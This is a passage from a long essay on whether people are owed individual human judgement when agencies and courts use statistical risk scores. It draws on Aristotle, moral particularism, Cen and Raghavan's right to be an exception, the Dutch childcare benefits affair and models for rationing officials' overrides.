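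In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished equity from strict legal justice. Laws have to be general, but for some matters no general rule is correct because, in the translation Binns quotes, "the raw material of human behaviour is of this kind". When a case falls outside what the lawmaker foresaw, an equitable judge decides it as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle compared this to the ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which was made of lead and bent to the shape of the stone.

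Equity lets the judge complete the law only where the general rule has gone wrong, and only in the lawmaker's spirit. It therefore supports having a human decide the cases a rule does not fit, but somebody has to notice the poor fit before the judge can help.

German lawyers call the ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case, and German administrative law puts it into practice. When officials "may" act under a statute, they must weigh the circumstances in light of the statute's purpose, and a court can annul their decision if they fail to use their discretion. Since 2017 the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin for official assessment. Legislators therefore choose, statute by statute, which decisions need a person, though the provision does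 not prohibit that person from consulting a score.

### Reasons that change direction

Aristotle thought general rules fail in some cases. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that morality needs them at all. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library.

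Something similar can happen in a housing office that ranks applicants for emergency accommodation. A close relative with a spare room in the same town normally lowers an applicant's priority, because she has somewhere to go. If she left home because that relative beat her, the same fact raises her priority, because he can find her. A simple points system cannot express this, since it subtracts the same number of points for a nearby relative every time. A slightly more complicated formula can:

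priority = 10 − 3r + 6rv

Here r is 1 if a close relative with a spare room lives nearby, and v is 1 if the applicant is fleeing that relative. Each is 0 otherwise. An applicant with no such relative gets 10 points, one with a helpful relative gets 7, and one whose violent relative lives nearby gets 13. The decision trees in the New York bail model can learn such reversals from data without anyone specifying them.

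Reversals alone therefore do not rule out a formula. A particularist must also argue that the list of relevant conditions is never complete. If the violent relative has gone to prison, the applicant may be able to use the house safely, unless his brothers, who took his side, still have keys. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and no housing office will ever see most of them. Housing files, unlike bail records, also contain no later outcome that would show which priority was right.

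Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), accept Dancy's view that a fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, but argue that principles can specify when this happens. Brad Hooker objects that nobody could rely on a particularist, who might decide in any new situation that a promise no longer counts. The housing applicant has a similar worry, because she needs to know before her interview which facts will help her.

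Dancy himself allows that some features count by default unless something about the case stops them from counting, and this is probably the version of his view most useful to an administrator. A list of factors can serve most applicants, provided that someone with the authority to act can hear about exceptions such as the brothers with the keys. Officials may not listen for such exceptions, however. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees with a few cues accurately model judges' bail decisions.

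### Schauer's objection

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that sound generalisations are often as accurate as individual assessments and cheaper to use, and that many people see the resulting decisions as more uniform and fair. His deeper objection is that individual assessments also rest on generalisations, so they are not an alternative to generalising.

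Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, compares two ways of proving in court that an Uber injured a pedestrian. In one, an eyewitness whose testimony is 80% reliable identifies the car. In the other, nobody saw it, but 80% of the ride-hailing cars in the area are Ubers. People tend to regard the eyewitness as the more legitimate basis for liability. In Schauer's view, they overlook that the witness's 80% reliability is itself based on how often such witnesses are right in other cases. Geddes defends the preference on the ground that, if market share were enough to establish liability, rival companies would have little incentive to drive safely, because Uber would pay for their accidents. Like Huq's point about punishment, this defence concerns liability for past acts and does not obviously extend to forecasts.

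An official who believes an applicant because she answers steadily and has kept all her appointments is also relying on a generalisation about honest people. *Differences That Make a Difference* goes further and treats profiling as a universal feature of human cognition.

The objection succeeds against the strict definition of individual justice, because nobody could assess a case without using anything learned from earlier ones. It does not defeat the weaker claim that an official can choose which generalisations to apply after meeting the person, while the designers of a score have to choose them beforehand.

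Philosophers who still believe in a right to be treated as an individual have tried to define it in a way that allows the use of statistics. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we respect this right when we use all the relevant information reasonably available about a person. By this standard, the Australian department wronged Deanna Amato when it disregarded the earnings she had reported. But a model with 300 inputs might meet the standard better than a tired caseworker. Benjamin Eidelson argues that we should treat a person as partly the product of their own past choices. This requires a certain kind of information but, like Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, doesn't determine who should weigh it.

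Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, says both proposals avoid the absurd result that every generalisation about a person wrongs them. A lost child who asks a stranger in uniform for help judges the stranger by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong. But Beeghly denies that either proposal fully explains when stereotyping is wrong. She adds that fairness can require treating people as numbers, as when a lecturer marks exams anonymously. When the American government interned people of Japanese descent in 1942, it reduced Miné Okubo's family name to No. 13660. This was part of a terrible wrong, but the number alone doesn't explain why the internment was wrong.

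### A person's own record

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) answer Schauer directly in *People are not coins*. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by throwing it a thousand times, or by throwing a thousand similar coins once each. Similarly, an insurer can set a driver's premium from her own accident record or from the accidents of other people of her age and sex. They accept that both methods generalise, but they think only the second treats the driver as a specimen of a group and charges her for what other people did. They consider this wrong, but think a greater good can outweigh it. For example, an emergency doctor should use group statistics if that makes the patient more likely to survive.

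The distinction matches a common intuition but helps less in practice than it first seems to. As Viganò and colleagues point out, a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to see how often he reoffends. Even the driver's premium is hard to set from her record alone. If she has had no accidents in five years, her own accident rate is zero, and a premium based on it would also be zero. To set a sensible premium, the insurer needs to know how often other drivers with five accident-free years go on to crash.

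A drug-smuggling case suggests that courts sometimes want more than either a person's own data or data about other people. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021) discusses the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught bringing heroin into the United States. The sentencing court held him responsible for eight trips in all, so it multiplied the amount he was carrying when caught by eight. After he appealed, the case went back for resentencing. The prosecution then relied on average seizures from other smugglers at the same airport, and the appeal court sent the case back again because those figures described trafficking in general. The first estimate used only Shonubi's own data, so by the coin test it treated him as an individual. But it included no information about the other seven trips and, like Robodebt's averaging, filled the gaps in the record by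 calculation.

Jorgensen concludes that a lack of personalisation is not the objection to statistical sentencing, since a tool with many variables can tailor a sentence more closely than a judge working with broad categories. She also considers the philosopher Antony Duff's view that citizens should be presumed law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. This presumption explains what is wrong with statistical suspicion before a conviction, but not what might be wrong with statistical sentencing after one. She proposes that the procedures of criminal law must be justifiable to each person subject to them, and not only by their average results.

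For prediction, this means that a factor may count against people only if they can control it and can know that it counts. Any extra burden that people cannot avoid must also bring them benefits that outweigh it. Geddes reports that one of the 21 factors in Burgess's parole method was the nationality or race of the prisoner's father, so the method would fail the first condition. Jorgensen thinks the conditions exclude most uses of prediction in bail and street crime, but might allow some against white-collar crime. The conditions also apply to human judges, and she regards cash bail as unfair however a court sets it, since the median amount, $10,000, is about eight months' income for a typical jailed defendant. Sabera's *Beyond "Fairness"* builds on her account but goes further, arguing that predictive punishment is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish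 people only as far as they deserve.

Jorgensen's reply to Schauer seems the best of these because it explains why a perfectly accurate generalisation can still be unfair to someone. But while it restricts what may count against a person, it does not require a human to make the judgement.

### Keeping practical wisdom in practice

The remaining arguments are for having a human decide even if a machine would decide more accurately. One is that automation may weaken officials' own judgement. Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to weigh particulars and act well on them, by exercising it, much as they learn to play the lyre by playing. Every decision about whom to hire, punish or excuse is a chance to practise. If software takes over these decisions, officials may get worse at judging the cases it leaves to them, and perhaps at judging outside work too, even if every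 automated decision is fair.

Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe a case of lost discretion in *Practical Wisdom* (2011). Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, sentenced a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him 11 months, below the two-year minimum, and let him work by day and return to jail at night. He completed the sentence and found a new job. The prosecution appealed, a higher court insisted on the minimum penalty, and Forer left the bench. The case involved no algorithm, but sentencing rules, like software, can remove the need to weigh a person's circumstances.

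Clients could fairly object to receiving worse decisions so that officials stay in training. The argument for training officials on real cases is stronger where it benefits later clients. An agency that wants people to handle its hard cases and appeals has to let them handle some ordinary ones, because a caseworker who has only confirmed scores will probably not recognise an unusual case. This supports giving officials a regular share of cases to decide from start to finish, perhaps picked at random, but it is far from enough to justify having a human decide every case.

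Practising judgement does not reliably make officials wise. Some in Zacka's fieldwork had grown indifferent or suspicious under the pressure of their work. The prediction that officials' judgement will decay when their decisions are automated also comes from Aristotle's account of how character forms, not from measurements of officials before and after automation.

### A decider who could change places

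Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base the case for human judgement on democratic equality. They expect the argument that humans catch errors machines miss to weaken as machines improve. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions themselves, so that the parties could in a meaningful sense swap roles. They would therefore consider the legal system ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that another jury could one day try the juror, whereas a machine that convicts faces no comparable risk.

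Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, we might want human judges to be vulnerable to the kind of decisions they make because this restrains cruelty and favouritism. If a machine could be restrained by other means, making it vulnerable too would add nothing.

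*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that imagining oneself in the place of the person being judged makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. The argument has some force. If a program takes six months off the sentence of every defendant with a sick parent, the reduction becomes part of the standard sentence, and a defendant who receives it is getting an entitlement rather than mercy. But a defendant may care more about the shorter sentence than about whether it counts as mercy, and judges who show mercy more readily to people like themselves will distribute it unfairly.

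The argument supports having a human decide every case only in certain areas, most clearly in criminal jury trials. It is weaker in ordinary administration. A benefits officer with a permanent post is unlikely to need the benefit, and a judge is even less likely to stand trial for street robbery. But legislators who approve a tax formula will pay tax under it themselves, so a rule can have some of the reversibility that a particular official lacks.

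### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

A person who loses their liberty or income can reasonably ask why, and expect an answer from someone who could have decided otherwise. Some legal theorists base the right to individual treatment on a claim to an explanation when the state uses coercion. Jorgensen discusses a version by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who values explanations because people need them to hold institutions to account. To be useful for this, an explanation must make sense to the person and relate in some way to how the institution actually reached its decision.

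A risk score is a poor basis for explaining a decision to the person it affects. Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* describes how COMPAS, a commercial tool common in American courts, displays a defendant's risk as bars on a scale from one to ten. According to the accompanying report, the tool compares information about the defendant with data on a similar group, and does not predict the specific likelihood that this defendant will reoffend. A judge who relies on the score can therefore tell the defendant little more than how similar people behaved. Geddes argues that this displaces knowledge of the person's intentions and motives. A defendant's reasons for wanting to stay out of trouble matter less than the features he shares with people who reoffended, and he has less part in establishing the facts about himself.

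Human explanations can be less truthful than a printout. The bail judges believed they weighed many factors but almost always followed the prosecutor. The advantage of human officials is that they can answer for their decisions. They can listen to an objection, change the outcome and take the blame if the decision was wrong. Software can revise its output, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out, so a person or an institution has to answer for it.

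That person need not decide every case. Most people who get a favourable decision will never ask for reasons, and the others need someone who can hear their challenge and change the result. The argument therefore mainly supports having a human hear appeals, and giving reasons clear enough for people to know whether to appeal. Its weakness is that many people with good grounds never appeal. Even those who reach a human may find that the official can only answer for part of the decision. The officer who took Amato's call in 2019 corrected a date, but the averaging stayed. Huq noted in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right to a human decision. Unless the right specifies the official's powers, a call like Amato's could satisfy it.

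### How people react to being scored

People object to being scored for some of the same reasons as the philosophers. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which participants considered algorithmic decisions in different scenarios and with different styles of explanation. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. Some accepted predictions from a person's own past behaviour but objected to predictions from other people's, an intuition that Viganò and colleagues later defended. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. Binns and colleagues suggested that there may be no best way to explain such a decision.

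*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public thought proceedings before a human judge fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The paper calls this difference the "human-AI fairness gap", a term Lat mentions in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could interpret. Much of the human judge's advantage seemed to come from a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough. That belief could fade as machines improve, so these surveys are a poor basis for arguing that the state owes people a human decision whatever its accuracy.

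## The case for keeping the score and protecting exceptions

An agency that can't give everyone a human decision could use the score to decide ordinary cases and save its officials' time for the people it gets wrong. But the agency doesn't know who those people are. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision maker who could identify a rule's exceptions in advance would correct the rule. Such designs therefore differ mainly in who has to look for exceptions and how many they allow.

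### A right to be an exception

The computer scientists Cen and Raghavan argue that an agency must not assume that a rule learned from data suits the person it is judging. Before using the rule to harm that person, the agency must take care to exclude the possibility that they are an exception. The greater the harm, the more care it must take, though a cursory look is enough when little is at stake.

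Their legal model is American death penalty law. In the 1970s many states made death the automatic sentence for certain crimes, partly to make sentencing more consistent. Some juries refused to convict murderers because the sentence would be death. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider "the character and record of the individual offender" before imposing a death sentence. In 2012 it extended this requirement to juveniles facing life without parole. Legislatures may still set fixed minimums for lesser penalties, like the one that ended Judge Forer's career.

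Human rules have exceptions too, but different people tend to make different mistakes. An applicant whose CV puts off one employer may appeal to the next. If many employers use the same screening software, it can reject the same applicant at all of them. Cen and Raghavan describe a similar problem in welfare, where a model wrongly marks a few people as likely fraudsters and several agencies refuse them. The next model then learns from data in which those people never received benefits.

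They trace exceptions to four sources. Sampling bias means that a kind of case appears too rarely in the data, such as a medical condition that occurs only once. Low model capacity means that the model is too simple for the pattern, like the housing points system that always subtracts points for a nearby relative. Distribution shift occurs when an agency uses a model on people unlike those in its training data, such as an American crime model applied in Britain. Partial observability means that the model never receives the fact that distinguishes two people. For example, a computer science department that admits students on degree subject and grades alone will miss the history graduate who has since worked as a programmer.

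Better data can reduce errors from sampling bias, a richer model can reduce those from low capacity, and retraining can reduce those from distribution shift. Errors from partial observability are harder to reduce without asking the applicant, who may be the only person who knows the missing fact.

Cen and Raghavan propose three tests for deciding whether a rule is fit to use on someone: harm, individualisation and uncertainty. The agency first assesses how much harm each possible outcome would do. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. Uncertainty has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and from choices the person has yet to make, so nothing anyone could know today would remove it.

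Individualisation alone is not enough, and it can make predictions less reliable. If a hospital uses a model that compares each patient with similar earlier ones, adding the patient's height and weight at every age describes the patient more fully but leaves fewer earlier patients who match.

An invented example shows how the tests go beyond a threshold. A court detains anyone with a risk above 50%, and two defendants, Smith and Jones, both score 60%. Smith's score is based on 5,000 earlier defendants with the same recorded facts, of whom 3,000 reoffended. Jones's is based on ten, of whom six reoffended. With the usual 95% margin of error, the true rate is between about 59% and 61% for people like Smith, and between about 26% and 88% for people like Jones. Under the threshold, the court would detain both. Under the right to be an exception, it would have to find out more about Jones or release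 him. It would still have to justify detaining Smith, because even if 60% is exactly right, 40 in every 100 people like him would not reoffend if released.

In some cases no amount of information would justify the harm. Cen and Raghavan imagine a state deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even if the prediction used every fact available at birth, most of us would still reject the confinement.

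Whether an agency violates the right does not depend on whether its decision is correct. If a court tossed a coin to decide whom to jail, it would wrong even the dangerous people it jailed, because a coin is not a fit basis for such a decision. A careful court can respect the right and still be wrong. To show that the right was violated, a jailed defendant therefore does not have to prove what he would have done if released.

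### Who has to prove what

At present, agencies can usually defend a score by citing its average accuracy, and the person scored must show why it fails in their case. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, could not examine how the tool scored him because its method was a trade secret. The court answered that he could have denied or explained the information that went into his report, and that the tool's use of gender improved its accuracy. Cen and Raghavan object that average accuracy could not establish whether the tool suited Loomis, and that he could hardly have checked its training data.

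They would make the agency justify the rule before using it, by stating the possible harm, the information the rule considers and how the decision allows for uncertainty. If a human uses the tool to make the final decision, its output must show how uncertain the prediction is in a form that person can use. Someone who thought the agency had failed one of these requirements could contest the decision through a staged process modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person would first have to show the failure. The agency could reply that a different decision would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person could then win by describing a better procedure that avoided these problems.

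The reply about resources could remove much of the protection the right offers. Under Robodebt, for example, the Australian department could have argued that checking each person's actual fortnightly income would cost too much. A court would then have had to decide how much expense the state must bear to avoid a false debt, and the proposal offers little help with that decision. Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to other work and give no figure for how certain a decision-maker must be, so somebody must still decide where to set the threshold.

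The proposal also begins with harm to the person facing the decision. That works well for benefits, where a wrong payment mostly costs money. In bail, however, Jones may attack someone if he is released, and a victim might reasonably object that under the contest procedure this risk comes up second, and only in the agency's reply.

The right is less demanding than individual justice because it allows an agency to use generalisations that it has good reason to think fit the person. It also doesn't require a human decision-maker. Software could respect the right in Jones's case by detecting how little information it had and not recommending jail.

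### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Lawyers have long protected exceptions with hardship clauses, and a recent Dutch case shows what can happen when an agency applies a strict rule without an adequate hardship clause. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority's benefits office settles the amount afterwards. For years, parents could have to repay everything because of even a very small irregularity.

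Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €8,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the office reclaimed the full €8,000. Under a proportional approach, the parents would keep the benefit in proportion to the costs that had plausibly been met. Here that is €9,500 out of €10,000, so they would keep 95% of the benefit and repay €400.

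The official explanation of a later compensation scheme, in the government gazette Staatscourant (2020), acknowledges that many households fell into serious and sometimes lasting financial trouble. It attributes this to the rules themselves, how the office enforced them, and how officials and courts interpreted them.

The office also used a risk model that learned from past cases to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. A fairer model would have spread the scrutiny more evenly, but under the all-or-nothing rule a parent with a €500 gap would still have lost €8,000.

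According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had recommended a hardship clause as early as 2004. The cabinet declined because the tax service had to run like a "machine" and exceptions would be too much work for the number of cases involved.

*Op zoek naar evenwicht*, a Dutch legal study, describes as common the claim that officials in the affair had no room for leniency because they had to follow the letter of the law. *CS Wetsvoorstel versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (Poelmann, 2024), a professor's lecture to tax advisers, rejects the view that the statute left the courts no room. The sequence of events supports Poelmann. The Council of State's judicial division had earlier accepted the all-or-nothing approach, but ended it on 23 October 2019 by reinterpreting the law. Parliament changed the statute only in the following year.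 It seems the courts could have found the exception sooner, though a clause stating it plainly would have made it much harder to overlook.

### What the Dutch reform changed

One of the two protections for future cases in the 2020 Act (Staatsblad, *Wet hardheidsaanpassing Awir*, 2020) requires the benefits office to weigh the interests directly involved in each decision. It also prohibits consequences for the person that are disproportionate to the decision's purpose. The duty to weigh interests applies only as far as other legal provisions leave room for it, so a sufficiently rigid rule can still override it.

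The other is a wider hardship clause, which lets the finance minister, in agreement with the other ministers concerned, issue policy rules for particular cases or groups of cases in which the law produces serious unfairness. The official handling a parent's case does not have this power. If she sees an injustice that the statute does not let her correct, she has to get ministers in The Hague to notice it. This keeps exceptions consistent between officials, which should address concerns about noise, but it suits recurring problems better than unusual ones.

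The Act created several kinds of payment for past cases. Parents whom the strict system had treated too harshly could claim a hardship payment if the normal period for revising a decision had passed and the office had reclaimed at least €1,500 for a given year. Others could seek compensation for "institutional bias" in the way the office had treated them. A parent whom the office had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence, and therefore refused a personal repayment plan, could receive 30% of the reclaimed sum. The Act also had committees advise on individual files, and required the office to show them information that had influenced a case but was not in the file. If the office rejected a committee's advice to the parent's disadvantage, it had to give additional reasons.

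The government also proposed a follow-up law, the *Wet verbetering uitvoerbaarheid toeslagen* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). Its explanatory memorandum covers proportional entitlement, reduced recovery and giving people a chance to state their view.

A more ambitious reform would amend the General Administrative Law Act to extend such protections to Dutch administration generally. The cost that worried the cabinet in 2004 has become an obstacle. Gemeente.nu's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2026) reports that, after some sixty assessments, the bodies that would have to carry out the reform supported its aims but put the cost of the 2024 draft at €300 million a year or more. The cabinet had set aside €10 million a year from 2030. In June, the interior minister told parliament that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages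 (Heerma, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*).

According to Gemeente.nu, the cabinet is still considering a broader proportionality test for exceptional cases, and has assured agencies that ordinary large-scale decision-making can continue. It also wants agencies to contact people who object to a decision, but would let each agency choose when early contact is useful. For now it has dropped proposals for a duty to correct obvious errors, more frequent hearings before financial decisions, and access to the relevant documents before a person objects. These were among the proposals most likely to help people discover that they have a case. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) records that in October members of the lower house were still asking when they would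 learn the bill's final content.

A narrower bill has moved faster. The Dutch lower house passed it on 2 July 2026 (Eerste Kamer, 2026), and the senate must now consider it. According to a summary on a site that tracks legislation (BILL, *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*), the bill gives agencies more room for warnings and individual treatment when they enforce social security rules, and gives people more protection against recovery.

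### Rationing exceptions

If exceptions cost money or use up scarce places, an agency might limit how many each official can make. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how an official should use a limited number of exceptions. In their model, two households arrive in each period and only one can be given a place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The official can see how much each household would benefit, and may override the rule if the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the worse-off household would benefit at least as much. If the two households are otherwise similar, an override would produce a gain half the time.

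The official has K overrides to use over T periods. Write V(τ, k) for the total welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. Her best policy is to override when a gain is available and:

gain ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping one more override for the remaining periods. This value falls as time runs out, because she has fewer chances left to use the override, and it is lower when she has many overrides left.

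The simplest useful case has two periods and one override. In the second period the official has no reason to save the override, so she will use it on any gain. Saving it in the first period is therefore worth the gain she can expect in the second. Since a gain is available only half the time, that is half the average size of a gain, and she should use the override in the first period only for a gain above this threshold.

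| Possible gains | Average gain, when available | Threshold | Best policy in the first period | Chance of an override in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (90%) or 50 (10%) | 6.8 | 3.4 | Save the override unless the gain is 50 | 5% |
| 6 (50%) or 8 (50%) | 7 | 3.5 | Override for either gain | 50% |

The average gains in the two offices are almost the same, but an official in the office where gains are 6 or 8 should override ten times as often in the first period as an official in the office where a gain of 50 is possible. Where a gain of 50 is possible, using the override at the first opportunity gives an expected total of 5.1, and waiting for a larger gain raises it to about 5.7. Where the gains are 6 or 8, waiting for an 8 would lower the total, because the next case is unlikely to be much better and may offer no gain at all.

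Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this. Multiplying every gain by ten multiplies the threshold by ten, so the official overrides exactly as often as before. Her behaviour depends on the shape of the distribution, above all on whether a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest. In a simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, officials facing rare, very large gains kept most of their overrides until late, while officials facing more even gains used them at a nearly constant rate.

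The size of the gains can matter. If each gain in the first office rose by 10, to 12 or 60, the threshold would be 8.4 and the official should override at once. This changes the shape in the relevant sense, because the small gains are no longer small compared with the large ones. But adding the same amount to every household's benefit from a place has no effect, because the gain is the difference between two households' benefits.

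The result gives managers a reason not to judge officials by how often they override the recommendation. An official who rarely does so may be saving her overrides for an emergency, or she may have stopped reading the files, and a manager cannot tell which from the override rate alone.

An exception in the model is quite different from what Aristotle meant by one, or what someone defending the amputee or the sole carer would mean. By default the place goes to the neediest household, and each override gives it instead to a household that would benefit more. The official treats the override as a means to a fixed goal, total welfare. An agency could count other things as gains, such as sparing a child the loss of a parent, without changing the mathematics, but someone would have to put a number on them.

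Rationing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a person has a right to be an exception. In the first office, a household that would gain 2 more from the place is refused so that the official can save the override for a possible gain of 50 in the second period. Half the time, no gain is available then and the override goes unused. The policy is still the best one for the total, but that is hard to explain to the household.

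### How caseworkers used discretion in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. The caseworkers used no scoring tool in those years, so they had no recommendations to override. The researchers instead fitted a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household, treated its predictions as the caseworkers' usual practice, and counted each placement that differed from them as an override.

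Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions varied with the places available. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week (one standard deviation), the odds that a caseworker would put a household in a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of moving a household up from the predicted shelter to transitional housing were 10% higher, although the evidence for this was weaker. The odds of a departure were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November and December than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

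In the model, using overrides early is best when gains are fairly even. But a family that has waited through a weekend may be in a worse state by Monday, which alone could produce more departures from usual practice. The link with free places could also arise because caseworkers are more generous when they have more to give. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

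Some of the departures may be errors by the tree, and nobody knows how many. The researchers also did not observe what households gained from their placements. The records therefore suggest that caseworkers respond to scarcity when they use their discretion, but we cannot tell from them whether the exceptions went to the right people. An earlier study by the same group found that caseworkers in this system were more likely to depart from usual practice for households with less acute needs, which gives some reason for concern.

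### Letting the machine grant but not refuse

A simpler design lets software make only decisions that favour the person, such as granting an application, releasing a defendant or closing an inquiry. All other cases wait for an official, who alone may refuse, detain or demand money. This fits Cen and Raghavan's principle that harm is what needs justification, although they set no fixed rule for which decisions a machine may make.

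This approach would have stopped Robodebt. The department could have let the software close every file in which the reported income matched the tax record, and sent the rest to officers. Working at their pace from before the scheme, officers would have needed around 43 years to check every discrepancy from the scheme's first three financial years, so the department would have had to hire many more people or pursue only the largest and clearest cases. Either way, hundreds of thousands of people would not have received a demand based on averaging alone. The delay would have cost the Treasury some money but harmed almost no one else.

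Applicants for a benefit are in a different position, because waiting itself harms them. A disabled person who waits eight months for a carer goes without one for those months, just as if the application had been refused. A grant-or-queue rule therefore needs a time limit and a remedy when it expires, such as a provisional payment. Otherwise an agency can save money by understaffing the queue, without anyone having to sign a refusal.

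Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, shows another way the rule can be bypassed. States must renew a person's cover automatically if data they already hold show that the person is still eligible. Otherwise they send a form, and people who don't return it can lose their cover without anyone finding them ineligible. When states resumed these checks in 2023, after a pause during the pandemic, most people who lost cover lost it for procedural reasons of this kind. To protect people who don't reply, states would have to phone or visit them instead of ending their cover.

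The Dutch affair shows risks in both halves of the design. Parents received their money fairly easily, as an advance, and were harmed when the office reclaimed it. A machine that grants too freely can leave people in debt the following year, so the restriction has to cover recovering payments as well as refusing them. The Dutch risk model queued files for officials to examine and did not itself refuse anyone. Those officials applied a merciless rule without knowing why each file had been selected. Whether such an examination should count as a human decision depends on the legal tests of human involvement.

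The design also assumes that granting one person's application does not mean refusing another's. That is roughly true of a tax credit or a pension, but not of transitional housing in St. Louis, where places are limited. Software that could only grant applications there would in practice refuse whoever applied after the places ran out. Granting a defendant release on bail may also harm someone else. A legislature could reasonably let software release people at very low risk, but letting it grant release and never refuse it is much less appealing for defendants near the risk threshold.

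### Exceptions for those who ask

Most protections for exceptions require people to claim that their case is an exception, and people differ greatly in their ability to do that. The Dutch hardship payment, for example, went only to parents who applied before 1 January 2024. *Staat van de wetgeving 2026* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a Dutch government letter on complex legislation, says that people with time, knowledge, money and help can cope with a good deal of complexity, while those without them get stuck. Someone in serious trouble is likely to be short of all of these.

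The 2020 Act addressed part of the problem. Unless a parent indicated otherwise, it treated a request under any one of the payment schemes as a request under all of them, so she did not have to work out whether she had suffered hardship or institutional bias. Rules like this cost little and could be used more widely, but they do not help a parent who has stopped opening letters from the tax office.

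Dutch municipalities have the opposite fear. Their association's assessment of the wider reform (VNG, 2024) reports concern that no-cure-no-pay firms, lawyers and frequent complainers would exploit the new protections and take up officials' time. Some of that is bound to happen. But a firm that takes a share of the winnings may be the only help a person without money can get, and if its clients keep winning, that may indicate a problem with the agency's rule.

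An agency can also look for exceptions before anyone asks. Cen and Raghavan place this duty on the decision maker, and software can do some of the work. It can automatically refer people like Jones, whose score is based on very few similar cases, to an official. It can't flag the applicant whose violent relative has a spare room if no one has recorded the violence. To find her, the agency should at least ask every applicant an open question, such as whether anything would make the usual outcome unsafe, and have someone read the answers.

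### When exceptions multiply

The other objection is that officials may make too many exceptions. Like Meehl's clinicians, they may too often believe they have found a fact, such as a broken leg, that justifies overriding the prediction. If each official grants every exception that seems deserved, outcomes will again depend on which official an applicant gets, and the agency will have paid for a score that has little effect on its decisions.

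Cen and Raghavan reply that a right to be an exception does not make everyone an exception, and that disliking a decision is no ground for contesting it. That settles the question in principle, but an agency with 100,000 files also has to consider how many people will try to contest. If 5% do and each contest takes an official four hours, the agency needs 20,000 hours a year, or about a dozen full-time posts. That much work may be reasonable when a family could lose its home because of the decision. It's harder to defend for a €40 correction, where the sliding scale of care helps by letting the agency dismiss small complaints quickly.

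Once an exception has come up often enough, an agency can write it into the rule, so that later applicants do not need a lawyer or a sympathetic official to get it. In a decree published in Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch government used its hardship clause to make exceptions for whole groups. One was for people whose welfare loan had become a gift in a later year. Another allowed rent benefit for orphans under 23 who remained in the family home, including those who had lost one parent.

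These categories have exceptions too. An orphan who has just turned 23 may be no better able to pay the rent than one a month younger. But fewer people now need an individual exception, and officials have more time for each of them. For this to work, the agency has to record each exception, the reasons for it and the later results. Meehl wanted such a count to restrain clinicians who found broken-leg cases too often, and an agency could also use it to decide which exceptions should become rules.

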